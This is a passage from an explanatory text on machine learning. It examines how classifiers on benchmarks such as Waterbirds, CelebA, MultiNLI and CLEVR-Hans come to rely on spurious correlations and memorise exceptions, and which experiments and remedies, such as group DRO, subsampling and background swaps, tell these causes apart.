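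de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, compared several models on CLEVR-Hans. Their own system, SAA-CBR, lists the objects in a scene and then classifies it by a formal debate in which stored cases count for or against each class. OC-NAL is an earlier argumentation system, NS-CL is the neuro-symbolic model of Stammer and colleagues, and ResNet18 is a standard image network. They dropped one of the seven classes from the larger version, leaving six.

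| Model | Three classes: validation | Three classes: test | Six classes: validation | Six classes: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| OC-NAL | 66.9 | 68.8 | 15.6 | 15.8 |
| SAA-CBR | 75.6 | 75.1 | 62.2 | 62.9 |
| NS-CL | 98.9 | 82.4 | 96.0 | 91.3 |

OC-NAL was more accurate on the test set than on the validation set in both versions. De Olim Gaul and colleagues take this as a sign that argumentation helps the system learn rules that hold beyond the confounders, but they acknowledge that OC-NAL fails on six classes. Random guessing among six classes of equal size gives 16.7%, and OC-NAL scores below that on both sets. The rise of 0.2 points is also smaller than the variation between runs. If a system hasn't learned the task, its results can't show whether it would have used the shortcut.

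The three-class result deserves more attention, since 67% is twice the chance level. OC-NAL's accuracy probably didn't change much, even though it rose by 1.9 points and the standard deviation between runs was only about 0.4. If every run used the same 2,250 validation scenes and 2,250 test scenes, repeating the training doesn't average out the luck of which scenes ended up in which set. At this accuracy, that luck alone produces differences with a standard error of about 1.4 points. OC-NAL's rules probably depend little on the colour grey, and its accuracy is still some 30 points below the ceiling. According to de Olim Gaul and colleagues, the system could learn from only ten representative examples per class.

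ResNet18 shows most clearly how a weak network's drop in accuracy can look small. Its accuracy fell by 1.5 points on six classes, compared with 11.6 points for the CNN that Stammer and colleagues trained on all seven. But the two networks lost similar shares of their accuracy above chance. ResNet18 fell from 14.3 points above chance to 12.8, a loss of 11%, and the CNN fell from 81.8 to 70.2, a loss of 14%. On three classes, the losses were 40% for ResNet18 and 44% for the CNN.

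*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet-18 on versions of CLEVR-Hans without the planted correlations, and it reached 97.9% accuracy with three classes and 98.7% with seven. The architecture therefore doesn't explain the baseline's weakness either. De Olim Gaul and colleagues' conclusion that purely neural approaches cannot perform well on this task rests on an undertrained baseline.

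NS-CL has the largest drop in the table, 16.4 points on three classes, but also the highest test accuracy in both versions. Experiments by Stammer and colleagues showed that it relies on grey. Someone who needed correct answers about cubes of any colour would still choose it over SAA-CBR, whose accuracy barely drops.

Turan and colleagues use the drop from validation to test as their measure of "shortcut robustness", with lower values counting as better. Their own system (NCV) turns an image into a list of concepts, and a nonlinear classifier then decides from a small selection of them. They compared it with two simpler classifiers that see all the concepts. These are the results for seven classes when every training image of a confounded class has the planted correlation:

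| Model | Confounded validation | Test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90.4 | 85.3 | 5.1 |
| Nonlinear | 98.1 | 90.7 | 7.4 |
| NCV | 98.4 | 92.2 | 6.2 |

The linear model is the most robust of the three if judged by the drop alone, but it makes almost twice as many test errors as NCV. Its error rate is already 9.6% on confounded validation images, about two thirds of its 14.7% on the test set. It got only 89.1% even when Turan and colleagues trained and tested it on data without the planted correlations, so its main problem is that a linear rule can't express the classes. More varied data didn't fix that. When 20% of the training data lacked the correlation, its drop shrank to 2.7 points but its test accuracy rose only to 87.2%, while NCV reached 97.7%. Turan and colleagues report test accuracy beside the drop and don't call the linear model robust.

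### Test accuracy above training accuracy

A model sometimes scores higher on new examples than on its training examples because of how the developer measured training accuracy. Training software usually reports accuracy measured during training, under conditions that differ from those of the final test.

The reported training accuracy is often an average over all the batches in an epoch (one pass through the training set), while validation accuracy is measured after the epoch ends. Suppose a network improves steadily from 60% to 80% during its first epoch, so the reported training accuracy is 70%. If the network then scores 78% on held-out examples, it seems to do 8 points better on new data, although it is really 2 points worse. This distortion shrinks as training levels off.

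Dropout has a more lasting effect. It switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, to keep the network from depending too much on any one of them. Training accuracy is therefore measured with some units off, while test accuracy is measured with all of them on.

Augmentation, or randomly altering the training images, makes the examples harder. For its photographic datasets, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* used random crops, mirror images, colour shifts and a 10% chance of turning an image gray. A crop may cut off a bird's head, and a network can easily score lower on such crops than on whole test photographs. Augmentation can also change what a network learns. The same paper describes it as a way of removing features, so a model trained on randomly recoloured images may rely less on colour. That would be a real improvement, but a developer can't distinguish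 it from the effect of harder training examples by looking at the reported training accuracy.

The remedy is to score the training examples again after training, with dropout and augmentation switched off. Otherwise the overfitting part of the gap comes out too small. If the software reported 90% instead of 100% for the invented model with memorised exceptions, the overfitting part would seem to be −6.8 points instead of 3.2. Comparisons with the ceilings can mislead in the same way. A Colored MNIST network with a reported training accuracy of 84% appears to have learned only the colour rule, but a proper measurement might give 87%, which would show some memorising.

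If the test accuracy is still higher after a second scoring, and by more than chance would explain, the test examples may be easier, or the spurious correlation may be stronger in the test set than in training. In the gap formula, the shortcut part is negative when q is larger than p and A is larger than B. A network that learned the colour rule from the 80% environment of Colored MNIST would score 80% there and 90% in the other training environment, and the 10-point gain would come from its reliance on the shortcut.

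## Models that use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions

In the invented model with memorised exceptions, accuracy on conflicting photographs drops by 45 points from training to new photographs, which looks like overfitting. Accuracy on new photographs is also 44 points lower for conflicting ones than for agreeing ones, which looks like shortcut reliance. Both gaps reflect the same mistakes, the 45% of new conflicting photographs that the model gets wrong.

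### Three patterns in the rarest groups

Sagawa and colleagues found this combination in real networks. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from dark hair and gender is the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. In their third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nobody", so negation is the spurious feature.

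On each dataset they compared ERM with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Under ERM, a group that makes up 1% of the data has 1% of the influence. Group DRO instead minimises the loss of the group whose average loss is highest. It keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and scales each example's parameter update by its group's weight. It needs group labels for the training examples but not for new ones.

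They trained each kind of network in three ways: to convergence with standard regularisation, with a penalty on large parameters that was 1,000 or 10,000 times as strong, and for only a few epochs. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. They did not report results with the strong penalty for MultiNLI, where it didn't help.

| Regularisation and dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
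|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard, CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard, MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty, Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty, CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping, Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping, CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
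| Early stopping, MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, ERM fits the rare groups almost perfectly in training but gets between a third and three fifths of their new examples wrong. These networks have memorised much of the minority, but not all of it, because a network that classified by background alone would get almost every new waterbird on land wrong, and the waterbird classifier got at least 60% of them right.

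Group DRO alone changes little on CelebA and MultiNLI. A network with almost no loss on any training example has nearly minimised both its average loss and its worst-group loss. Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO and ordinary training as performing similarly here, but on Waterbirds group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was 17 points higher. With at least 642 images in the test group, that gap is too large to be sampling error, although a second training run might have given a different figure.

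Under the strong penalty, ERM fails to fit the rare group. On Waterbirds, it classifies 35.7% of that group correctly in training and 21.3% in test, so most of the test error is already present in training. Under the same penalty, group DRO gets 97.5% right in training and 84.6% in test, so it has largely learned the rare group.

The drop from training to test accuracy is about the same in these last two cases, 14.4 points for ERM and 12.9 for group DRO, but their test accuracies differ by 63 points. Someone looking only for overfitting would conclude that the two networks overfit about equally. Average test accuracy would not separate them either, since the two methods' averages differ by at most 3 points in every row of the table.

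In the early-stopping rows, group DRO scores higher on test data than on training data for both image datasets, by 12 points on Waterbirds. This may be because the training figures are averages over an epoch in which the network was still improving.

### Larger networks and the noise control

If memorisation is part of the problem, a network with less capacity to memorise might do better. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues varied network size in a companion study, *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). They trained with a loss reweighted to give every group the same total influence. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in test. The large networks reached zero training error, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they varied the size of a simpler classifier built on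 the outputs of a fixed image network. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a small version that still made mistakes in training. Among versions large enough to fit all the training data, the lowest was 42.4%. Average test error fell as size increased on both datasets.

The result depends on the reweighting. With plain ERM, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every size, because a small network that can't fit everything misclassifies the rare groups, as the strongly penalised one did. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested plain ERM more widely, with several architectures for images and text. Larger networks never did worse on the worst group. Networks pretrained on another dataset improved with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and going from 18 to 152 layers cut the worst-group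 error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Networks trained from scratch stayed about the same. The CelebA result therefore doesn't show that large models rely more on shortcuts in general. Size does harm when the training objective would otherwise have forced the network to account for the exceptions.

To test whether the spurious feature was responsible, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which they could remove it. With the feature present, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the feature with noise unrelated to the label, large models no longer did worse and one of them had the lowest worst-group error, so the capacity to memorise did no harm without a shortcut. This control has been run only on artificial data, so it supports the same explanation for CelebA but does not prove it.

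Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. In their dataset, each of the 3,000 training examples has 100 core measurements, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a variance of 100. Averaging them reduces the variance to 1, and a rule based on that average is wrong about 16% of the time. The spurious measurements are much less noisy and reveal the spurious attribute almost perfectly, but the attribute conflicts with the label in 10% of examples. To fit every training example, a model that uses only the core feature must memorise about 480 of them, while one that uses only the shortcut must memorise 300. If half the examples conflicted, the shortcut would leave 1,500 to memorise. Consistent with this explanation, large models had the lowest worst-group error when Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups.

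### Why memorisation removes the incentive to learn the core feature

In that dataset, the model relies on the shortcut because the core feature is noisy. In a photograph of a bird, the core feature is usually clear, so a model that used it would have hardly any examples left to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a network might also avoid an accurate core feature because that feature is more complex than the shortcut. Bayat and colleagues study a simple version of that case.

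In this setup, the label y and the spurious attribute a are each either +1 or −1. The probability that a equals y is above one half in training, for example 0.9, and exactly one half in test. Each input has three parts: a core feature that depends only on y, a spurious feature that depends only on a, and d random noise values that differ between examples. A factor γ enlarges the spurious feature, which makes it quicker to learn. The model is linear and predicts the label from the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs.

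The score has to point towards y for the answer to be correct. Let c be the core feature's contribution in that direction, and s the spurious feature's contribution when it agrees with the label. An agreeing example then scores c + s and a conflicting one c − s, plus the contribution of the noise in each case.

Without noise, the model can fit the conflicting training examples only if c is larger than s, which means it relies mainly on the core feature. It then also classifies new conflicting examples correctly. Bayat and colleagues observed this process in an experiment with γ = 5 and 90% agreement. The model first learned the spurious feature and became accurate on the majority, and the remaining errors on the minority then made it shift to the core feature.

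With noise, the model has another way to remove those errors. When d is large, the noise in one example is almost unrelated to the noise in any other, so a weight pattern that matches one example's noise raises that example's score and hardly affects the rest. The model can therefore leave c below s and raise the score of each conflicting training example separately. Its training loss goes to zero, and training no longer increases c. The noise in a new conflicting example matches no stored pattern, so its score is about c − s, which is negative, and the model gets it wrong.

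Whether training uses the shortcut and memorises the exceptions depends on how large the weights must be. With a very weak penalty on large weights, training approaches the solution that fits every example with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose that γ is 5, that every training example has to score at least 1, and that the squares of each example's noise numbers add up to 100. Using only the core feature then gives a sum of squared weights of 1. Using only the spurious feature gives 0.04, because the factor of 5 makes a weight of 0.2 enough, but every conflicting example then scores −1. Raising one of them by 2 points through its own noise adds 2²/100, or 0.04, to the sum. With 100 training examples, 10 of them conflicting, the total is 0.44, less than half the sum for the core feature.

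The solution with the lowest penalty is a mixture, with c = 0.28, s = 0.56 and a penalty of 0.28. It gives new agreeing examples a score of 0.83 and new conflicting ones a score of −0.28. It fits all 100 training examples but would be right about half the time on a balanced set.

With 1,000 training examples, 100 of them conflicting, the penalty for memorising is ten times as high, while the penalty for using the core feature stays the same. The solution with the lowest total penalty now has c = 0.78 and s = 0.17, and it classifies new conflicting examples correctly, with a score of 0.61. The switch from wrong to correct classification of these examples happens at about 210 training examples. In this setting, more data with the same 90% correlation would fix the shortcut reliance by making the penalty for memorising too high.

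Bayat and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows and the penalty shrinks to zero, training accuracy approaches 100% with or without noise. Without noise, the model's answer on new examples approaches y. With noise, it approaches a, provided that d is much larger than the logarithm of the number of training examples and γ is much larger than σ√(d/m). Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m is the number of agreeing examples. The first condition keeps the noise of different examples nearly unrelated, and the second makes the spurious feature fast to learn.

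These conditions don't seem to be enough. The example with 1,000 photographs can satisfy both, yet the model there uses the core feature. The theorem also appears to need the exceptions to be few compared with σ²d, the typical sum of the squared noise numbers. The mechanism is sound, but it applies only when the exceptions are easy to memorise, which noise alone doesn't guarantee.

The model-size study proves a theorem for its own linear setting, where the core feature is noisy. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise more as the number of exceptions grows, while a model that relies on the core feature has to memorise more as the whole training set grows. With enough noise features to memorise examples, the model's worst-group error is at least two thirds, while a model with no noise features can stay below one quarter. But the proof holds only when at most about one in 2,000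 training examples conflicts with the shortcut, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds.

Both theorems are about linear models that receive the core feature as a ready-made number. A network that works from pixels has to construct that feature and has no separate block of inputs for memorising. Bayat and colleagues' result is much more extreme than anything in the group DRO table, since their linear model gets every new conflicting example wrong. The theorems show that training can produce a model that uses the shortcut and memorises the exceptions, but experiments are needed to determine how far this explains a particular network.

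Direct evidence supports one part of this account, that the network learns the shortcut first. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) fed a network separate images of the bird and the background while it trained on Waterbirds. Its response to the background settled much faster than its response to the bird. They also prove, for a simplified network, that the spurious feature dominates early training if its strength times (2p − 1) exceeds the strength of the core feature, where p is the share of agreeing examples. At p = 0.95 the factor is 0.9, so a spurious feature only slightly stronger than the core feature can meet this condition. At p = 0.5 the factor is zero, so no spurious feature can meet it, however strong.

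### Why preventing memorisation is not enough

Even if memorisation lets a model ignore the core feature, a penalty that prevents memorisation may not help. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy further. Removing the noise from the inputs, as in Bayat and colleagues' first case, leaves the core feature as the only way to fit the exceptions. A strong penalty makes the exceptions harder to fit by any means, including by using the core feature.

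Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse the effect of the penalty in linear regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. To measure how much the model relies on the spurious feature, they keep that feature of an input and replace the core feature with one from an unrelated input. For example, a picture of a boat on blue water becomes a picture of a truck on blue water. If the model's output still varies with the original label, the model must be using the background.

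Without a penalty, and with more examples than parameters, the expected reliance on the background is zero, because the core feature fully explains the labels apart from random error. With a penalty, the model can keep its weights smaller by using both features, so it starts to rely on the background. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss on data from the training distribution lies in a range where this reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on a confounded held-out set would therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the background, even without any memorisation.

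They also show that models with many more parameters, built from random combinations of the inputs, behave like linear regression with an additional penalty. A very large model can therefore rely on a spurious feature even if the developer sets the penalty to zero. The analysis assumes normally distributed data and squared error, so it can't predict the Waterbirds figures, though the effect is in the same direction.

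### Looking for memorisation inside the network

Accuracy by group gives only indirect evidence of memorisation. Self-influence is a more direct measure. It measures overfitting on a single training example by how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls if that example is left out of training. Computing it exactly would mean retraining the network thousands of times, which would take too long, so Bayat and colleagues approximated it. In an ERM network trained on Waterbirds, conflicting photographs had higher self-influence than agreeing ones. Group DRO reduced self-influence, particularly for waterbirds on land.

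However, those scores depend on the shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi argue that the usual measures of an example's difficulty, including a common proxy for memorisation based on the example's accumulated loss, mostly reflect the spurious feature. An easily recognised duck on a forest background gets a high score because of the forest. High scores for conflicting photographs are consistent with the model memorising them as exceptions, but they don't show that the birds themselves were hard to learn.

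*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) investigates where memorisation happens in a network by switching off one to three channels (groups of units that each compute one feature across the image) in an ERM network trained on Waterbirds. Switching off the three channels with the largest weights changed training accuracy by 10.7 points for waterbirds on land and by less than 1 point for either agreeing group. Accuracy on new photographs of waterbirds on land changed by only 0.3 points, so these channels seem to store memorised details of the training photographs.

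The evidence is thinner than the percentages suggest. There are 56 waterbirds on land in the training set, so 10.7 points is six photographs. For landbirds on water, the same three channels changed training accuracy by 1.6 points and test accuracy by 2.2, which is the wrong way round for memorisation. The network had not memorised most of its exceptions either:

| Group | Training | Test | Drop |
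|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3 | 97.0 | 0.4 |
| Landbird on water | 47.8 | 35.7 | 12.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6 | 57.0 | 12.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6 | 96.3 | 1.4 |

The network misclassified 64% of new landbirds on water, but it had already misclassified 52% of those in the training set, so only 12 points of the error can be due to overfitting. It is more like the strongly penalised ERM network, which failed to fit the minority, than one that fitted all the training data. You et al. nevertheless attribute the poor results on the minority to memorisation in a few channels.

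They also fine-tuned networks to produce similar internal features with and without the most important channels. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 64.0% to 80.9%, a gain of 16.9 points. The fine-tuning also changed the loss function, and with the usual loss the gain was only 7.3 points. More than half of the improvement therefore depended on the changed loss rather than on suppressing those channels.

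Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, provide stronger evidence from a CelebA network that did fit its minority group. For each of 100 blond men and 100 people from the other groups, they removed channels one by one until the network's prediction changed, choosing channels that mattered for that image but little for others. Predictions for the blond men changed after fewer removals, which on its own could mean that the network was less confident about them. However, removing the channels tied to one blond man in the training set also improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases.

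Their method, FairDropout, makes memorisation easier to remove. In one layer, all examples share some units, and each training example also uses a random selection of the rest. Details of a single image tend to end up in these randomly assigned units, which the developer switches off after training. Worst-group test accuracy on CelebA levelled off at about 45% with the assigned units on, as with ordinary ERM, and was about 80% with them off. Since both figures come from the same trained network, the memorising units must have caused much of the low worst-group accuracy. Part of the gain could still come from a general shift towards answering "blond", which would raise accuracy on blond men and lower it on people with dark hair.

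### Which name to use, and which remedy

Researchers describe this failure both as overfitting and as shortcut reliance. Nanfack and Belilovsky call the CelebA result "minority-group overfitting", and in the group DRO study Sagawa and colleagues attribute it to differences in generalisation between groups. Bayat and colleagues say that memorisation makes spurious correlations worse. Both names fit the definitions used here, although by the gap formula most of the loss on a balanced set comes from the shortcut.

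"Overfitting" explains how the model got the exceptions right in training and why training stopped correcting it, but not why the errors fall on one group. The group's small size is only part of the reason. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but it has another 1,057 of waterbirds on water, and a network that classified by the bird could apply what it learned from all of them. The network has to learn the 56 separately only because it treats the background as informative. "Shortcut reliance" identifies which new examples the model will get wrong and better describes the cause of those errors, but it doesn't explain why a loss function aimed directly at the shortcut can have no effect.

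Each name also suggests a treatment, but none of these treatments has worked by itself. The usual responses to overfitting are a stronger penalty, earlier stopping, a smaller model or more data. With ERM, a stronger penalty and earlier stopping lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets, and a smaller model didn't help. The linear example shows how more data could work. But CelebA's smallest group has 25 times as many training images as Waterbirds' smallest group, and ERM's worst-group accuracy was still 19 points lower on CelebA, which is a reason not to count on more data.

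The usual response to shortcut reliance is to give conflicting examples more influence. Group DRO does this, but with standard regularisation it left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 41.1%. The model-size study explains why weighting fails here. If a linear classifier can fit all its training examples, training without a penalty leads to the same solution whatever positive weights the examples have. Once the examples are fitted, their loss is almost zero, and multiplying it by 20 leaves it almost zero.

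Regularisation stops the network from fitting the exceptions one by one, and group DRO stops it from leaving them misclassified. Together they brought worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Even so, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. In response, Sagawa and colleagues added a term to each group's loss that is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

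In subsampling, the developer discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, then trains with ERM. Half of the remaining examples conflict with the shortcut, so a model that relied on it would have to memorise half the data. In the model-size study, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of CelebA and got a worst-group error of 15.1% from a large network, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on everything with reweighting. However, the average error was 11.1%, higher than the 4.6% that plain ERM could reach on the full data.

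Some methods modify the network to reduce its reliance on the shortcut. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) shows, for a simple statistical model, that worst-group error rises as a classifier aligns with spurious directions in the data and falls as it aligns with core ones. It therefore proposes a penalty on the network's internal features. Retraining only the last layer is another option if the network has already learned the core feature.

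Most of these remedies need group labels, which many datasets lack. Bayat and colleagues use held-out predictions instead. They train two networks on different halves of the training set and take each example's prediction from the network that wasn't trained on it, so a correct prediction on an exception can't come from having memorised it. They then train a final network with a loss that puts more emphasis on the examples whose held-out predictions were wrong. This network reached 88.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without any group labels, compared with 66.4% for ERM.

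## Experiments that tell the causes apart

Accuracies on fixed splits are correlational evidence. A classifier may do worse on conflicting photographs because it relies on the background, but those photographs may differ from the agreeing ones in other ways. An experiment changes one thing, such as the background, the training mix or the number of examples. Each diagnosis implies which accuracies should change as a result.

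### Why a gap between groups is not proof

If photographers took most pictures of waterbirds on land at dusk, a classifier that ignored the background would still do worse on them, and the gap formula would count the loss as shortcut reliance. Labelling errors can have the same effect. If annotators mislabelled 10% of the conflicting photographs and none of the agreeing ones, a perfect classifier would have an A of 100% and a B of 90%.

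Class imbalance is another possible explanation. When waterbirds are rare, a classifier tends to predict "landbird" in doubtful cases, so it makes more mistakes on waterbirds whatever the background. Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water removes this effect, but it doesn't help with the dusk photographs.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, built a dataset that shows how large such differences can be. The task is to tell animals from plants, and the supposed spurious feature is whether the species comes from Asia or Europe. The region is so hard to infer that a linear classifier using a pretrained network's features predicted it no better than chance. An ERM network's accuracy still varied between groups, probably because some were harder to classify. The standard deviation was 6.5 points, about half the 12.7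 points on Waterbirds.

Bell and colleagues measure how much of a group's difficulty comes from the correlation by training the same network twice, once with ERM and once with every group given the same total weight, which removes the correlation from the weighted data. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst test group. Their statistic K is the logarithm of the ratio of the reweighted model's probability to the ERM model's. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds, 2.39 for CelebA and −0.15 for MultiNLI. It is −0.47 for the image dataset NICO++, even though accuracy varies between groups almost as much on NICO++ (10.8 points) as on Waterbirds (11.1 points).

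The NICO++ results suggest that large group gaps can have causes other than the spurious correlation. The MultiNLI results suggest the same, but that reading is doubtful because, with early stopping, Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO beat ERM by almost 12 points on the worst group. This is hard to reconcile with Bell and colleagues' finding that K hardly changed when they used group DRO or other settings. A high K is good evidence that the correlation matters, but a low K shows only that reweighting did not help.

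### Swapping only the spurious feature

A more direct control changes only the background. The developer takes new photographs, replaces each background with one typical of the other class, and counts how many answers change to that class. Both versions show the same bird with the same label, so difficulty, label noise and class frequency can't explain a difference. Many answers will change if the classifier relies on the background, whereas a classifier that only underfits or overfits will make about as many mistakes after the swap as before it.

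The photographs need to be new because a network may have memorised a training photograph by a detail in its background, such as an oddly shaped branch. Removing the branch could then change the network's answer, even if the network doesn't use land or water as a clue.

Editing can also damage an image. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) controlled for this in *Noise or Signal*, using ImageNet-9, a nine-class selection from the photograph collection ImageNet. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another image, either of the same class or of a random class. A ResNet-50 network scored 96.3% on the original images, 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. The 14.3-point difference between the two pasted versions measures reliance on the background. The other 6.4 points are lost even when the background is of the right class, so they probably come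 from the cutting and pasting. A developer who compared only the original and random-background scores would wrongly attribute the full 20.7-point drop to the background.

The choice of replacement background also affects the result. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made a network answer with the background's class. They searched for the worst case, so this figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary background misleads the network. Plain backgrounds have a different problem, because a network may never have seen an object on solid black. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) therefore tests objects on black, white and random noise, so that a result doesn't depend on one unusual background.

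Swaps can also reveal shortcuts for which the available data contain no counterexamples. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, used 1,000 generated pictures per description to test an image classifier trained on ImageNet. It recognised a peafowl in 100% of the pictures generated for "a photo of a peafowl", but in only 5.3% of those for "firemen and a peafowl". It classified 93.4% of the second set as a fire truck. Adding firemen may also have made the peafowl smaller or moved it to one side, but those changes would be unlikely to produce the same wrong answer so consistently.

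Counting changed answers can miss partial reliance. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive how far a swap should move a model's confidence. They assume that the core and spurious features are independent within each class and that the model has learned the training probabilities exactly. Then, for a spurious feature with value s:

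Model's log-odds = log-odds from the core feature alone + λ(s)

λ(s) = log[P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)]

Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of label 1 divided by that of label 0. In the made-up bird data, 95% of each class has the matching background, so λ is log 19, or about 2.9, for water and −2.9 for land. Swapping water for land lowers the log-odds of "waterbird" by 5.9. If the bird alone makes "waterbird" 99.9% likely, a land background lowers this to 98.1% and the answer stays the same. If the bird is partly hidden and makes "waterbird" only 90% likely, a land background lowers this to 32% and the answer changes. A developer who tests only clear photographs could conclude that the model ignores the background, so it is better to record the change in log-odds as well as whether the answer changes.

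### UNMASK: removing patterns from text

The text equivalent of a background swap is to rewrite a sentence without the suspicious pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this in *UNMASK* for two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they trained as classifiers on MultiNLI. They used a third language model to propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a sentence pair contains it. After statistical tests, they kept ten patterns that predicted a label.

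For each pattern, they had GPT-4o make small edits that removed it without changing how the two sentences were related. The short program confirmed the removal, and another language model checked that the relation was unchanged. They counted a pattern as exploited if the classifier's probability for the associated label fell by more than 3 points on average and the fall was statistically significant.

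BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six, with the same result in all three training runs. For example, removing negation words from the second sentence lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points. For three patterns that BERT exploited, the effect on RoBERTa was below the 3-point threshold and indistinguishable from zero. Both models had the same training data, so the correlations in the data don't alone determine which shortcuts a model will use.

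The pattern most strongly associated with its label, with an odds ratio of 10, was "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other. It failed the test for both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence that models don't necessarily exploit even a strong correlation. But removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing either of two patterns that passed on BERT. So it seems to have failed only on statistical significance, probably because it occurs in just 1% of contradictions, which left few examples to test. The three patterns that RoBERTa didn't use are better evidence for their claim.

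The edits can also change the correct label, as 6 of 100 did in an audit. If those six turned contradictions into something else, even a perfect classifier's probability of "contradiction" would fall by up to 6 points on average. That could account for most of the smallest effect that passed, 6.7 points, but less than half of the largest, 15.0 points for pairs of sentences that share more than two words. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that they removed patterns together when several occurred in one example, so each measured effect is an upper limit for that pattern.

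They ran a control on film reviews, where words such as "superb" and "worst" predict the label because they express the opinion the classifier has to detect. None of the 13 patterns they could test counted as exploited, and the average change in probability was below 1 point. Rewriting alone therefore doesn't seem to disturb a classifier much. The classifier may still rely on such words, since a rewritten review had to express the same opinion, presumably with different words.

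A large effect doesn't show that a feature is spurious either. In a dataset of online comments, removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Ravuru and Srivastava list the reliance on these words as a spurious pattern, but many people would regard insults as part of what makes a comment toxic.

### Training on the spurious feature alone

A developer can also blank out the core feature in every image, train a new network on what is left, and score it on new images with the same edit. This score estimates the shortcut-only ceiling. It depends on the data rather than the original model, so it is the same whether that model underfits, overfits or relies on the shortcut. A high score therefore shows only that the shortcut was available, though a score at chance makes reliance on it unlikely.

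In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise melanomas in photographs of skin lesions after hiding the lesions. They first blacked out the lesion along its outline, then covered it with a rectangle to hide its shape, and finally used a rectangle covering about 70% of the image to hide its size. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing yields 50%. Networks trained on the last version still had a higher AUC than the 67% averaged by 157 dermatologists on a separate set of 100 complete images. Networks trained on entirely black images scored 50%.

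The comparison with dermatologists is less informative than it seems. One of the two collections is a teaching atlas in which a standard medical checklist reaches 91.7%, so its cases are probably easier than the dermatologists' 100 images. The comparison with 50% still shows that the margins of the photographs carry information about the diagnosis. They also did when Bissoto and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on the other. The two collections may share the same artefacts, in which case testing on data from elsewhere wouldn't have removed the correlation.

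Blanked-out regions can leak information about the core feature. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained only on backgrounds reached about 40–50% accuracy on nine classes, where chance is 11%. But a network trained only on objects against black got about 23% on the background-only images. It had no useful experience of backgrounds, so it must have used something else, probably the size of the covered area. Bissoto and colleagues' largest rectangle reduces this leak but doesn't remove it, because they used a larger rectangle for lesions that needed one.

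Testing the original model on the spurious feature alone is more informative. On background-only images, a ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes scored 43.6%, while one trained on all of ImageNet scored 17.8%. The backgrounds were equally informative for both networks, but the second used them much less. This test can underestimate reliance because images without an object differ from the complete photographs the network was trained on.

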